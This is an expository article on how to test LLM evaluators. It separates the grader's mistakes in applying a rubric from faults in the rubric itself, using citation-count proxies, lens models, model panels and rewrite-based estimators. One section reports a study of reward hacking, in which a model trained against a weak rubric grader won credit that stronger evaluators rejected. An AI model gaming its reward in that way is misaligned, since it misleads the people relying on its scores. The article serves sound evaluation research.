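# Testing AI evaluators one proxy at a time: separating the model's errors from the faults of its grading criteria

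## Two sources of a wrong grade: the evaluator and its criteria

A model evaluator is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that reads a text and marks it. Exam boards and universities have begun to try such evaluators on student work. AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, and often use the marks as the reward in training. People usually check whether the marks are sound by comparing them with human marks. New Zealand's Qualifications Authority, which uses AI to mark reading, writing and maths tests, reports "80+%" agreement with human markers, according to a teachers' union paper described in the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

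*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 65 studies of models that marked essays. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on the most common measure, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores, whether high or low, don't show why a particular mark is wrong.

Evaluators normally work from a written rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics score several dimensions separately, and others break quality down into yes-or-no questions. Each criterion usually has a weight, and the grade is the weighted total.

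Suppose a lecturer gives a model two hundred first-year essays to grade with a rubric. The rubric awards up to 80 points for content and 2.5 points per citation, up to 20. The lecturer sees no value in a citation itself, but students who have read closely tend to cite more, and citations are quick to count. The number of citations is therefore a proxy, a visible feature that earns marks in place of the quality it is supposed to indicate. Its proxy weight, the share of the mark that the criteria give to it, is 20%.

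Whether a feature is a proxy depends on what the assessment is for. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, use the testing industry's term "construct-irrelevant factors" for features of a response that are unrelated to what the test assesses. Their example is writing sophistication. Spelling and sentence structure are part of what a language exam measures, but they are irrelevant in Walsh and Ivan's test, which asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders.

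If a student in the lecturer's course gets a wrong mark, the model may have miscounted the citations or misread the argument. Or it may have correctly applied a rubric that awards points for something other than quality. A better evaluator would fix only the first problem.

### Intended, criteria-correct and actual scores

Three scores are enough to pull the two problems apart. The intended score, $Q$, is the mark an essay deserves for the quality the lecturer wants to measure. The criteria-correct score, $R$, is the mark that follows from applying the written criteria without a mistake. The evaluator's score, $J$, is the mark the essay actually gets. Application error is $J - R$, criteria error is $R - Q$, and together they make up the whole error:

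$$J - Q = (J - R) + (R - Q)$$

The algebra is trivial, since $R$ cancels, but it is useful because one can often establish $R$ without settling $Q$. For the citation line, finding $R$ takes a careful count, a multiplication and a cap at 20, so two people with opposite views on what makes a good essay will get the same answer. For the content line, someone competent has to decide what correct application would be, so $R$ also involves some judgement. This is a good reason to begin with a proxy that one can count.

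$Q$ is harder to find. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face with concepts such as democracy or ideology, which have no directly observable, universally agreed score to check against. They separate the debate over whether a definition captures what people want to measure from the debate over whether the instrument measures what was defined. Their "instrument" includes both annotation guidelines and the classifiers that produce the measurements, whereas the identity above also separates the written rules from whoever applies them. This doesn't make $Q$ easier to find, because someone still has to set it and defend it. It is often easier to defend the claim that two essays deserve the same mark than to defend the mark itself.

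### Two essays that both deserve 70

Essays A and B have equally good content, and each earns 56 of the 80 content points. The lecturer cares only about content, so would give each essay the same 70%, or 70 out of 100. Essay A has 8 citations, which earn the full 20 points, so its criteria-correct score is 76. Essay B has 5 citations, which earn 12.5 points, so its criteria-correct score is 68.5.

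The evaluator marks the content correctly, but it counts 7 citations in A and 6 in B. (These counts come from *An Experiment on LLM Evaluation, Proxy Judgment, and Hallucination Assessment Under Constraint*, a small test of a Llama model and the source of the phrase "proxy-isolated" for grading on one proxy at a time.)

| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended score, $Q$ | 70 | 70 |
| Citations in the essay | 8 | 5 |
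| Criteria-correct score, $R$ | 76 | 68.5 |
| Citations the evaluator counts | 7 | 6 |
| Evaluator's score, $J$ | 73.5 | 71 |
| Application error, $J - R$ | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Criteria error, $R - Q$ | +6 | −1.5 |
| Total error, $J - Q$ | +3.5 | +1 |

The evaluator got both counts wrong, which put both marks closer to 70 than correct counting would have. An evaluator that counted correctly would have marked A 6 points too high and B 1.5 points too low. This one was off by 3.5 points on A and 1 on B, so ranking the two by total error would favor the one that miscounts.

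That is luck, because the miscounts happened to go in the opposite direction from the criteria error. If the evaluator had counted 4 citations in essay B instead of 6, an error of the same size in the other direction, $J$ would have dropped to 66. That is 4 points too low, whereas perfect counting would have made it 1.5 points too low. The cap can also hide a miscount. If the evaluator had found 9 citations in essay A, the essay would still have earned 20 points, and the mark would have shown no application error.

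Averages can also hide errors. The evaluator's two scores have the same mean as the two criteria-correct scores, 72.25, because the differences of −2.5 and +2.5 cancel. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a similar result with real essays. In that study, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria. Their overall marks were "relatively well aligned on average" with human marks, but their marks on individual criteria differed considerably. The study compared the models with human markers and had no independent $R$, so these differences are not strictly application errors, but they show that similar overall marks can hide disagreement on individual criteria.

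### Both errors in published experiments

Application errors are often mundane. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes evaluators that overlook a requirement the rubric states, or add one it does not contain. One rubric asked a programmer to fold similar software tests into a single reusable form. GPT-5.4 passed the work because some tests had this form, ignoring the repetitive ones that remained. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right search filters because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

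Such mistakes are much more common with some evaluators and items than with others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic graders, reports balanced accuracy from 55.65% to 84.81% across 18 model evaluators (guessing scores 50%). Those figures cover the harder half of rubric items that were already in dispute, so they overstate the everyday error rate. Evaluators may be less reliable on citations. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, model and human evaluators disagreed slightly more often on criteria about references and citation quality, after allowing for the number of such criteria. However, judging whether a reference is adequate is harder than counting to eight.

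Evidence of criteria error comes from studies that keep the same evaluator and change the rubric. Language models now write many rubrics, and Chen and colleagues report that these favor surface features such as format and length while neglecting things like feasibility and safety. In one experiment they survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judging accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 difficult comparisons. In another, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for evaluators to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric. Criteria error probably doesn't account for all of these differences, because a vague rubric is also harder to apply and so can cause application errors.

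The closest published counterpart to the identity is an experiment by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, rewarding answers that a second model graded highly against a rubric for each question. To find the grader's mistakes, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models and counted the criteria that the grader credited but all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

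To find faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared strong evaluators that used the rubric with strong evaluators that did not. Training with the better grader had reduced application error but left a large criteria error. Evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while *Checking the Checkers* reports that evaluators without it preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

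In this comparison, the panel is a proxy for $R$ and the evaluators without a rubric are a proxy for $Q$. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. That is respectable, but the three language models may all miss the same kinds of mistakes, and the panel would then approve them.

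### Three claims, three comparisons

The complaint that model evaluators "fall for" proxies can mean at least three things, and it is easy to present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the model makes errors when the criteria give weight to a proxy. Testing it means comparing $J$ with $R$ on texts graded under those criteria, which requires someone to determine the correct answers beforehand. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that measuring how often an evaluator errs, and in which direction, requires such predetermined correct answers, called gold labels. Essays A and B are enough to establish the claim for one evaluator on those two essays. They don't show whether the weight on citations contributed to the mistakes, because the model might count citations just as badly when the criteria give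 them no weight.

A stronger claim is that the model errs more when the proxy carries weight than in the neutral condition, where the grading task is the same but the proxy has no weight. Testing this requires the same evaluator to grade the same texts in both conditions. A miscounted citation changes the total by 2.5 points when citations carry weight and by nothing when they don't, so errors in the total marks will rise even if the model behaves identically in both conditions. A fair comparison uses either the content marks or citation counts that the model reports in both conditions.

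Deleting the citation line from the rubric is not a clean way to make the task neutral either, because it may change the content marks for reasons unrelated to proxies. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes evaluators whose verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria they judge with it, even though the text stays the same.

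The strongest claim is that weighting a proxy raises the model's errors more than it raises people's. Testing it requires human evaluators to grade the same texts in both conditions, with the same time and information as the model, so that the two increases can be compared. Suppose the model's wrong verdicts on content go from 10 in 100 to 18 in 100 when citations start to count, and people's go from 15 to 25. Then the first two claims are true of the model, but the third is false, because the model's errors rose by 8 and people's by 10. The model is also the more accurate grader in both conditions. Without human evaluators, researchers could not distinguish this case from one in which people's errors barely rise.

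Agreement with human marks cannot replace these comparisons. When a person and a model apply the same rubric to the same essay, any error in the criteria affects both marks equally, so the difference between the marks reflects only their errors in applying the rubric. They can also give the same mark for different reasons. The model gave essay A 73.5 because it missed one of the eight citations, but a person could count all eight and still give 73.5 by taking 2.5 points off for a weak paragraph. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about UK university marking. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the reasons that models and a certified rater gave for their marks on 30 essays by students of Chinese. The reasons were no more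 alike where the marks matched than where they differed by one point, though the sample was small and the models are now old.

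## Choosing a proxy and fixing the correct answers

Researchers must establish the correct marks before the evaluator starts work, which is much easier for some proxies than for others. They therefore begin the experiment by searching the rubric for candidate proxies.

### Auditing a rubric

A template for the search comes from *How Evaluation Proxies Can Displace Professional Judgment*, an unreviewed post that the forum LessWrong rejected automatically. The post voices suspicions about automated grading and offers no data, so only the template is worth borrowing. It examines a rubric for an assignment in which students describe a court case. Relevant details earn 50% of the marks, interpretation 30%, referencing 10% and English 10%. Each suspect feature gets a row with four columns:

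| Intended evaluation | Rewarded proxy | Failure state | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the case | Many in-text references | References make a good first impression, which lasts even if the reasoning is weak | Must graders withhold judgment until they have read everything? |
| Understanding of the case | Many quotations | Quotations pass for comprehension, and hurried graders miss misreadings | Would the meaning survive without the quotations? |
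| A summary that addresses every question | One section per question | The layout earns marks regardless of what it contains | Would an accurate, complete answer in another layout get a lower mark? |
| Use of one particular source | Reliance on that source alone | Students avoid outside material even where it would help | Would a student lose marks for an outside source that strengthens the argument? |

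The failure states mix application errors with criteria errors. A grader who is swayed by references, or who overlooks a misread quotation, is applying the rubric badly. But if the rubric itself rewards the layout and the single source, a flawless grader would reward them too. Splitting the template's third column in two would separate these kinds of error.

The audit questions are also uneven. The question about layout can be answered by changing the layout and grading again, which tests whether layout affects the mark. The question about references concerns only the instructions to graders, so neither answer would show whether references affect the mark. A better question is whether the mark would fall if the student made the same points with half as many references.

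The last row describes a proxy only if the teacher wants to know how well students understand the case. If the teacher wants them to practise reading a court's judgment, working from that judgment alone is the task.

Stated weights can also mislead. Referencing carries 10% in this rubric, but a separate rule gives zero to any answer without references, except on the first question. Under another rule, a reference without a page or paragraph number will "NOT BE COUNTED". Taken literally, these rules could give an excellent answer zero because of one missing page number. Recording a proxy weight of 10% would therefore badly understate how much the references matter.

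References are still the best of the four candidates for a first experiment. They are easy to count, and an experimenter can add or remove several without rewriting the argument, whereas cutting quotations also removes some of the content.

### A useful sign in one course, a useless one in another

The lecturer who gives 2.5 points per citation may be right that close readers cite more, but that could stop being true as soon as students learn what a citation is worth. In other settings it may never have been true. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI models that search the web, reports that 30.6% of their citations distort the source. People seem to reward poor citations anyway. In *Search Arena* (2025), which analyzed users' choices between models' answers, irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29).

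A feature can be a poor sign of quality without misleading a particular evaluator. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined four model evaluators and found that all of them favored answers with more diverse citations. A higher total number of citations, however, made two of them less likely to prefer an answer and had no clear effect on the other two. Walsh and Ivan found that padding an answer with meaningless text did not fool their model-based scorer. Duplicating text generally lowered the score, although it had raised scores in studies of older systems.

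The same marking system can also behave differently at different universities. Corsi and colleagues correlated marks with 33 surface features of student work at three universities. The combined machine marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of these features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. A pilot on the lecturer's own essays would therefore be more informative than a list of known biases.

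### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment as looking at something through a lens of imperfect cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would live. The physicians had to infer survival time from what they could see on the slides. Researchers then compared the estimates with the number of months the patients survived.

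Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, set out the standard version as two linear equations. If $Q$ is the intended score, $J$ the evaluator's score and $X_1, \dots, X_k$ the cues, they are:

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j}X_j + \epsilon_e$$

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{i,j}X_j + \epsilon_i$$

The weights in the first equation describe how well each cue predicts quality when the other cues stay the same. The weights in the second describe how much each cue changes the evaluator's score. The $\epsilon$ terms are the variation the cues don't explain. If citations don't predict quality in this course but each one raises the evaluator's score, the weight on citations differs between the two equations.

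A mismatch doesn't show whether the error comes from the rubric or the evaluator. The rubric has its own weights, a third set that the lens model lacks. Suppose that citations predict nothing and each of the first eight adds 4 points to the evaluator's mark. The 2.5 points that the rubric accounts for are criteria error, and the 1.5 that the evaluator added itself are application error.

The lens model equation combines the two sides:

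$$r_a = R_i\,R_e\,G + C\,\sqrt{1-R_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and true quality. $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict quality, and $R_i$ measures how consistently the evaluator follows its own weights. (Neither is related to $R$, the criteria-correct score.) $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high when the evaluator's weights suit the task. $C$ is the correlation between the two $\epsilon$ terms.

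If $R_e = 0.7$, $R_i = 0.8$, $G = 0.6$ and $C = 0$, then $r_a$ is about 0.34. Making the evaluator perfectly consistent raises $r_a$ to 0.42, while giving it the right weights without changing its consistency raises $r_a$ to 0.56. If the wrong weights came from the rubric, correcting the rubric would therefore help more than using a more careful evaluator.

The equation has limits as a grading tool. An evaluator that takes 10 points off every essay has the same $r_a$ as one that doesn't, so $r_a$ can't replace $J - R$. The equation is also linear, so it can't represent a cap at eight citations. Scholten and colleagues object that it uses one fixed set of weights, although people change which cues they use from case to case. In ordinary essays, the cues also tend to rise together, since a longer essay usually has more citations and more argument. This makes it hard to tell which cue changed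 the mark unless someone deliberately changes one.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used this approach to compare language models with organizations. They estimated each side's weights from its decisions on the same cases, then scored the similarity of the two sets from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Telling the models how the court had weighted the facts raised the lowest score, GPT-5.4-nano's, by 0.91.

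The second test used a bank's past credit decisions. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet both agreed with the bank's records about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished these two very different policies. The bank's decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment. A model that copied those weights perfectly would discriminate even though it had no application error.

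### Seeing a cue and acting on it

An evaluator might give citations too little weight because it doesn't detect them, or because it detects them but doesn't use that information. Its score alone doesn't show which.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested them separately, though not on grading. In their central test, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked a model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again. They tested 13 models on 500 scenarios and sent each model 24,000 requests, including tests of other cues such as the order of the reports.

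On the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, several models identified the better source almost every time but differed widely in how much this affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol scored 100% on identification, and its choice followed the better record every time. GPT-5.4 also scored 100%, but the swap shifted its choices by only 6.3 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 99.5%, and the swap had no effect. For a related model, Qwen3.5-27B, Zhang and colleagues looked only at the scenarios in which it had identified the better source both times. The swap still shifted its choices by only 0.7 points, so a failure to identify the better source can't explain the small effect.

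They then tried to change how much the record mattered. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the record's effect on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing the same facts by source added nothing, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4. The same treatment had little effect on a smaller Qwen model. Irrelevant text of similar length cut Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the reports from 41.8 points to 16.0. So if a longer rubric changes an evaluator's marks, the added length alone may be the cause.

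The scenarios were artificial and the disputes had no correct answer, so a larger effect isn't necessarily a better one. But the method carries over to essays. The model counts the citations in one request and grades the essay in another, without seeing its count. The experimenter then changes the number of citations and has the model grade the essay again. A wrong count suggests that the model failed to detect the citations correctly. If the count is right but the content mark rises with the number of citations, the model is giving them the wrong weight.

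The counting question isn't a perfect test of detection either. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states told the texts apart well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. So a model that reports 7 citations may have better information in its internal states than in its answer. This is little use to a lecturer, but it might help a developer who plans to retrain the evaluator. Laubrock also found that training one model on 2,000 labeled news texts improved its answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed them on chat messages.

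### Counting citations by script

For a countable feature, a short script is the cheapest source of correct answers. It costs almost nothing per essay and gives the same count every time, but it also repeats the same mistake every time, and someone still has to decide what counts as a citation. Suppose an essay contains these five references:

- (Mill, 1859, p. 12)
- (ibid., p. 14)
- Mill (1859)
- (Mill, 1859, p. 30; Taylor, 1851, p. 3)
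- (Taylor, 1851)

| Counting rule | Citations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Each place where a reference appears | 5 | 12.5 |
| Each work, every time it appears | 6 | 15 |
| The same, but only with a page number | 4 | 10 |
| Each different work once | 2 | 5 |

All four rules are reasonable, and the court-case rubric is close to the third. An evaluator that reports 5 citations is correct under the first rule and 3 too high under the last. If the researchers choose a rule after seeing the 5, their choice determines whether the evaluator made an error. The evaluator's counts of 7 and 6 for essays A and B are mistakes only if a rule fixed in advance gives 8 and 5. The evaluator's instructions also need to include that rule. Otherwise the evaluator has to guess what the lecturer meant, and a different count may only show that the rubric was vague.

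Even with a rule for what counts as a citation, the script can be wrong. A script that looks for a name and a year inside brackets would miss "ibid." and "Mill (1859)" and find 3 citations, a total that none of the rules gives. Before the evaluator grades anything, a person should count the citations in a sample of essays by hand and compare those counts with the script's.

### Expert labels

A script can't check whether an essay explains a quotation correctly, so two qualified people usually judge each item independently and then settle their disagreements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* shows how much work this takes. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. Each pairs one criterion with an AI system's work, either a research report or a record of a programming task, and the evaluator has to decide whether the work meets the criterion.

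The researchers first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One, for example, required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They tried out nine annotation teams and chose the most accurate for each type of work. An internal group then labeled everything again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of items (a kappa of 0.81, which corrects for chance), and the researchers rechecked the disagreements against the evidence. The labeling took about 500 hours, which they value at $24,500, or roughly 12 minutes and $10 per item.

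They then scored 18 models against the final labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied criteria that the evaluator passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. Of the 843 programming criteria, 698 were satisfied, so an evaluator that passed everything would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Evaluator | Research reports | Programming |
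|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The best models appear about as good as people, but the comparison favors the people because their own labels went into the answer key. The researchers rechecked only the items on which the two groups disagreed, so any mistake both groups made stayed in the key, and a model that got that item right loses credit.

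The scores also depend on the subject of the criterion and on the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on criteria about the format of research reports and 86.4 on those about logic. On a smaller set of programming items, an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria in one request lowered every tested model's programming score, often by 10 points or more. An experimenter should therefore ask about one criterion at a time and treat each result as specific to the model and prompt used.

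Expert labels leave out some of what makes grading difficult. The researchers removed ambiguous criteria from RuVerBench, so it provides little evidence of how well evaluators apply vague criteria, which are common in real rubrics.

### Panels of models

A cheaper option is to let several strong models vote, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their reference panel. Any mistakes that the models share weaken the evidence from their agreement, and a standard formula shows by how much. It converts $n$ evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

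$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

A panel is worth as many independent evaluators as it has members when their correlation is zero, but only one when it is perfect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten evaluators built from five small open models, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent evaluators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine larger models, which were worth about 2.2.

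Kohli's nine models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the nine together on one dataset and better on two others. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, since many items had also divided the 100 people, but that would hardly explain why the models so often chose the same reading.

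Using evaluators from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. Each was right on 91–93% of items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three evaluators were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the enlarged panel's majority was right less often than that of the original three, 91.5% against 93.3%, because the weaker models made many more errors.

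The three best-known models in RuVerBench also seem to share far more mistakes than chance would produce, although RuVerBench calls their 16.1% error overlap on research reports surprisingly low. These models make few errors, so if the figure is the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent models with the same accuracy would overlap by only about 4%.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that exam grading needs no panel. When models had a rubric with the official answer, small and expensive ones gave the same scores, and the choice of model explained 0.2% of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the models agreed less. These results are a good reason to write down the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the scores were right, because models that share a mistake also agree. First-year essays also rarely have an official answer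 to match.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel on a small set of trusted labels to measure its members' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For the two hundred essays, the lecturer would count every citation by script and have two colleagues label the content of a sample. If the panel does well on the sample, it can supply the content marks for the rest. Otherwise, the lecturer is better off using fewer essays, with labels that people have checked.

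## Making versions of a text that differ only in the proxy

Correct labels show where an evaluator went wrong, but not why. If it gives overly generous content marks to the essays with the most citations, the cause could be the citations or, if those essays are also longer, their length. Collecting more essays of the same kind won't show which it is.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a version of this for panels of model evaluators. Let $q$ be a text's quality, $c$ a surface feature such as length, and $x$ the list of scores that the panel gives the text:

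$$x = uq + vc$$

The lists $u$ and $v$ hold each evaluator's response to quality and to the feature, respectively. Shin and Sala assume that quality $q$ and the feature $c$ are independent and follow the same bell curve. Swapping $u$ and $v$ then leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores, however many we collect, whether the panel rewards quality or length.

Editing a text avoids the problem. If an edit changes the feature $c$ but not the quality $q$, subtracting the old scores from the new ones cancels out quality and leaves the effect of the feature plus some noise. Shin and Sala used such differences to reweight panels of small open models. This reduced the average error on Yelp reviews by 27% compared with the best existing method, but by only 2% to 5% on five other scoring tasks.

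### Building a matched pair

The base essays should cover the whole range of quality, because extra citations might help a weak essay and do nothing for an excellent one. Walsh and Ivan divided their test's scoring range into ten equal bands and took up to two answers from each band for each of 30 questions. Some bands were empty, so they got 545 answers instead of 600.

They sorted the answers by the scoring system's own marks. If those marks vary between gradings, some answers reach the top band by luck and will probably score lower next time, whether or not anyone edits them. The lecturer can avoid this by using human marks to choose the essays, or by grading the unedited essays again alongside the edited ones.

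The next step is to change only one feature. The small Llama test behind essays A and B merged paragraphs and citations, so it couldn't separate their effects. Removing a citation that supplies the only evidence for a claim weakens the argument and makes the essay worse, so it is safer to add or remove redundant citations, such as a second source for a claim that already has one. The edit also has to change the count under the rule being used. If the rule counts each place where a reference appears, a second source inside the same brackets doesn't raise the count.

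Then someone has to check that the proxy changed. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a language model was asked to expand 50 short answers, and 16 of the "expansions" came out shorter than the originals. The first version of the study mentioned this in an appendix but apparently still scored response A as the longer one in every pair. It concluded that all five evaluators preferred shorter answers.

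When Soumik relabeled the pairs by their actual length, three of the five evaluators preferred longer answers. On a scale from −1 (always the shorter answer) to 1 (always the longer), Gemini 2.5 Pro went from −0.24 to +0.40. The relabeling could explain the whole change. If the model chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs whose labels had been reversed, and chose the longer answer four more times than the shorter one in the other 34, it would score −0.24 before the relabeling and +0.40 after.

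It is harder to check that the content did not change. For citations, a script can delete every reference from both versions and confirm that the remaining text is identical. If the wording has changed too, people have to compare the content without knowing which version is the original. The lecturer should discard pairs that fail but keep a record of them, since the essays that are easiest to edit may not be typical.

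### Hand edits, scripts and model rewrites

| Method | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | Features that are part of the sentence, such as "Mill (1859) argues" | It is slow, and the editor may improve the text in passing |
| Script | References in brackets, repeated text, spelling errors | The result may read badly |
| Model rewrite | Tone, complexity, reading level | The model changes other things as well |

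Even careful instructions don't prevent unwanted changes in model rewrites. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite answers at six reading levels while keeping their meaning. The originals averaged 54 words, while the six sets of rewrites averaged 42 to 49, including the set that was harder to read than the originals. Shin and Sala tell the rewriting model to preserve things like claims and numbers, and they discard rewrites that fail automatic checks. Such checks can easily catch a missing number but are less likely to detect a weakened argument.

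For citations, the best method is probably to combine hand editing with a script. The lecturer adds real, redundant references by hand, all in brackets, to make the version with many citations. A script then deletes most of them to make the version with few. The two versions are otherwise identical, and adding the references without a model avoids the risk of invented sources.

When a model does the rewriting, it helps to test both adding and removing the proxy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to name the behaviors that a second model's scores reward. They tested each explanation by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one of their better setups, adding the behavior raised the score in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59%, but only 48% passed both tests. About a quarter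 of the explanations that passed the first test failed the second. Some of these explanations may have been good but failed because the rewrite was bad.

### RATE: rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use rewrites that change more than the intended feature. The method, called the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how a feature affects the scores of a reward model, a model that scores answers while another model is being trained. The method works with any evaluator that gives numerical scores.

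Let $J(y)$ be the evaluator's score for text $y$, and let $w$ be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ be the same text with and without the feature. The aim is to find the average of $J(y(1)) - J(y(0))$, but usually only one of the two versions exists.

The naive estimator compares the $n_1$ texts that have the feature with the $n_0$ texts that don't:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} J(y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} J(y_i)$$

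It includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups.

The single-rewrite estimator has a language model produce the missing version. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. The estimator averages these differences:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} J(y_i) - J(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ J(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - J(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

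Each difference compares a person's text with a model's version of it, so it also includes anything else the model changed.

RATE has the model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the feature's original value, then leaves the original text out of the comparison:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} J(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - J(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ J(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - J(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

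Both texts are now rewrites by the model, so a side effect of rewriting, such as tidier formatting, appears in both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, uses the same sequence of baseline, rewrite and re-rewrite.

Reber and colleagues average the differences separately for texts that originally had the feature and texts that didn't, then combine the two averages, weighting each by the size of its group. The separate averages are worth keeping because removing citations from an essay that has many may not have the same effect as adding them to one that has few.

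To test the method, they needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. GPT-4o rewrote each review to change how it started, and it also corrected the typos, which nobody had asked it to do. One review received these scores:

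| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as though starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by two points. The RATE estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

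In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the link grew stronger, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward but stayed near zero, and the RATE estimate hardly changed. So a single rewrite isn't always badly wrong, but it is hard to know in advance when it will be.

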